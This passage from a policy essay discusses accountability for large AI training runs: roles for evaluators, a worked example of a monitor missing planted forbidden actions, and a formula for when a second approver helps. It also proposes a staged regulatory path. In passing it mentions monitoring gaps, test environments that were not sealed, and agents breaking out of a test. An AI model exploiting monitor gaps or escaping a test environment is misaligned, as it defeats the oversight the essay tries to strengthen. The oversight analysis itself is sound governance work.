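| Advise | The executive, who may refuse the advice | The executive, with reasons for any refusal | Her advice and the reply | The same | The company and the executive; the evaluator for careless advice |
| Approve | The executive proposes and an official consents | The executive first, then the official | The evidence and reasons she gave the official | The company, or the official by refusing or withdrawing consent | The company and the executive in full; the official for a careless approval |
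| Operate a control | The executive decides on the run; the evaluator runs the monitoring | Each for her own part | Alarms, faults and changes, which someone else must check | The company, or the evaluator through the control | The company and the executive for the run; the evaluator for faults in the control |

If the evaluator only observes, she notes that a fifth of the tasks have no monitoring, and the run begins on Monday. If she can test, she might place 20 forbidden actions in the monitored tasks and find that the monitor catches 17. The executive then knows that the monitor misses some forbidden actions even in the 80 per cent of tasks it covers.

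At the next level, the evaluator advises the company to leave out the unmonitored tasks until the monitoring is ready. The executive refuses, saying that those tasks run on computers with no internet connection. That is a good reason if it is true. The evaluator can check it, and she certainly should, because in the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that test environments it had believed were sealed had been open to the internet. If the computers turn out to be connected, the executive has signed a false statement, which is much easier to penalise than poor judgment.

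An official who approves the run has to explain why 80 per cent was enough. That approval doesn't reduce what the executive has to explain, since she asked for consent when she could have waited two weeks. An evaluator who runs the monitoring herself becomes part of the company's defences and can no longer judge them impartially.

A three-month run also requires more than one decision, because the model may improve faster than expected or engineers may give it new tools. The executive should sign again when either happens, when a monitor fails, and before restarting after a pause. Otherwise, managers could treat an evaluator's acceptance of the original plan as acceptance of a run that has since changed a great deal.

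METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run fits the first two rows. METR will examine versions of the model saved during training and records from the monitoring. OpenAI calls the run its largest "to date", so METR may be studying decisions that managers have already made, though its findings could still improve the next run.

### Dilution as the price of a second veto

The strongest objection to focusing on managers' responsibility is that it may matter little if a run could kill a great many people. Penalties work by making managers fear the consequences, but a company can't pay for damage far larger than its own value. Executives in a race may also convince themselves that the danger is small. It would then be better to have a second party who can stop the run, even if her presence makes managers somewhat less careful.

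The earlier model shows how good she would have to be. Suppose managers find a share e₀ of dangerous flaws when they work alone, and a smaller share e₁ when someone else must approve the run. If she stops a share s of the flaws they miss, fewer flaws escape than before only if:

(1 − e₁)(1 − s) < 1 − e₀

which is the same as:

s > (e₀ − e₁) / (1 − e₁)

If managers would find 60 of 100 flaws on their own but only 30 with an approver, she must catch more than 43 per cent of the flaws they miss for more to be found in total. If managers still find 50, she needs to catch just over 20 per cent. At a careless company, where managers go from finding 10 flaws to finding 5, about 5 per cent is enough.

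The formula does not include the size of the harm. A greater possible catastrophe raises both the value of a good approver and the danger of a poor one, so it can't by itself justify diluting management's responsibility. The objection also holds only if the approver is good at finding flaws that managers miss. She may not be if she trained with the company's researchers, sees only the evidence they give her, and has no agreed way to measure the danger.

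Still, the objection is right that penalties after the event are a weak defence against the worst outcomes, and that almost any competent second check would help at a careless company. But outsiders don't know how careless a company is until they have examined it. Planting flaws in plans, as suggested earlier, would give them some idea.

A government can also obtain much of the benefit without asking anyone to approve runs. An official could have the power to stop a run that the executive has already signed. Managers then have no consent to cite, though they could still point out that the official did nothing. The cost is that a dangerous run goes ahead if the official overlooks it, whereas under a system of approval it would wait. For most runs the power to stop is probably enough. For the few that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, waiting for approval is the better default, provided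 that several safeguards are already in place:

- A public official gives the approval under a law. A private evaluator may test and recommend, but she should not hold a veto while the company can choose or dismiss her.
- The executive signs first, and the law says that approval reduces neither her duty nor the company's liability.
- A missed deadline never counts as consent.
- The evaluator chooses which records to inspect and which employees to interview in private. If the company refuses, the official may refuse the run.
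- Her team runs some tests of its own and writes down its concerns before it reads the company's safety case.
- The company can add a safeguard or stop the run without asking permission, so it can never blame the official for a delay in making the run safer.
- Someone outside the agency regularly reviews a sample of approvals, including those for runs that went well.

No evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI currently works under all these conditions, so evaluators there should only observe, test and give advice that managers can refuse.

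### Building oversight from few rules

A government with few rules should begin with the managers, because that needs the fewest officials. It could require every developer above a spending threshold to name an executive responsible for each large run, write a safety case before the run starts, keep a record of objections, and report serious incidents. Evaluators already inside the developer could then compare what they saw with a signed document.

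Next it should secure the evaluators' access. Leicht argues that evaluators could be tougher once the government required their presence. They would also need a steady income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is who will pay. An agency could collect a fee from developers and distribute it to evaluators, which would at least prevent a company from rewarding a lenient evaluator.

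Officials should get the emergency power to stop a run at about the same time, well before any approval system is set up. An official doesn't need deep expertise to act on a call from an evaluator who has watched agents break out of a test. But she should have to answer the call by a deadline and give her reasons, so that her own silence is on record too. A mistaken stop would be expensive for the company, so it should be able to appeal within days.

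Common standards would come next. Leicht suggests an industry body that agrees minimum standards with guidance from the government and appoints evaluators to check them. He reports that many observers expect such a body to be ineffective if the industry designs it alone. Even modest written standards would help with the problem of silence, though, because courts and boards could compare a company with those standards and not only with an evaluator's behaviour.

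The government would need large numbers of its own examiners only at that point. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety. Those examiners could take over the most sensitive tests, order companies to correct weaknesses, and judge whether internal audit was working.

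Approval should come last, and only for the most dangerous runs. By then officials would have several years of safety cases, test results and accidents to compare a new plan with. If dangerous runs arrive sooner, a government may have to start approving them with less experience than it would like. It should then apply the rules about signatures, liability and missed deadlines from the first day, since none of them requires expert staff.
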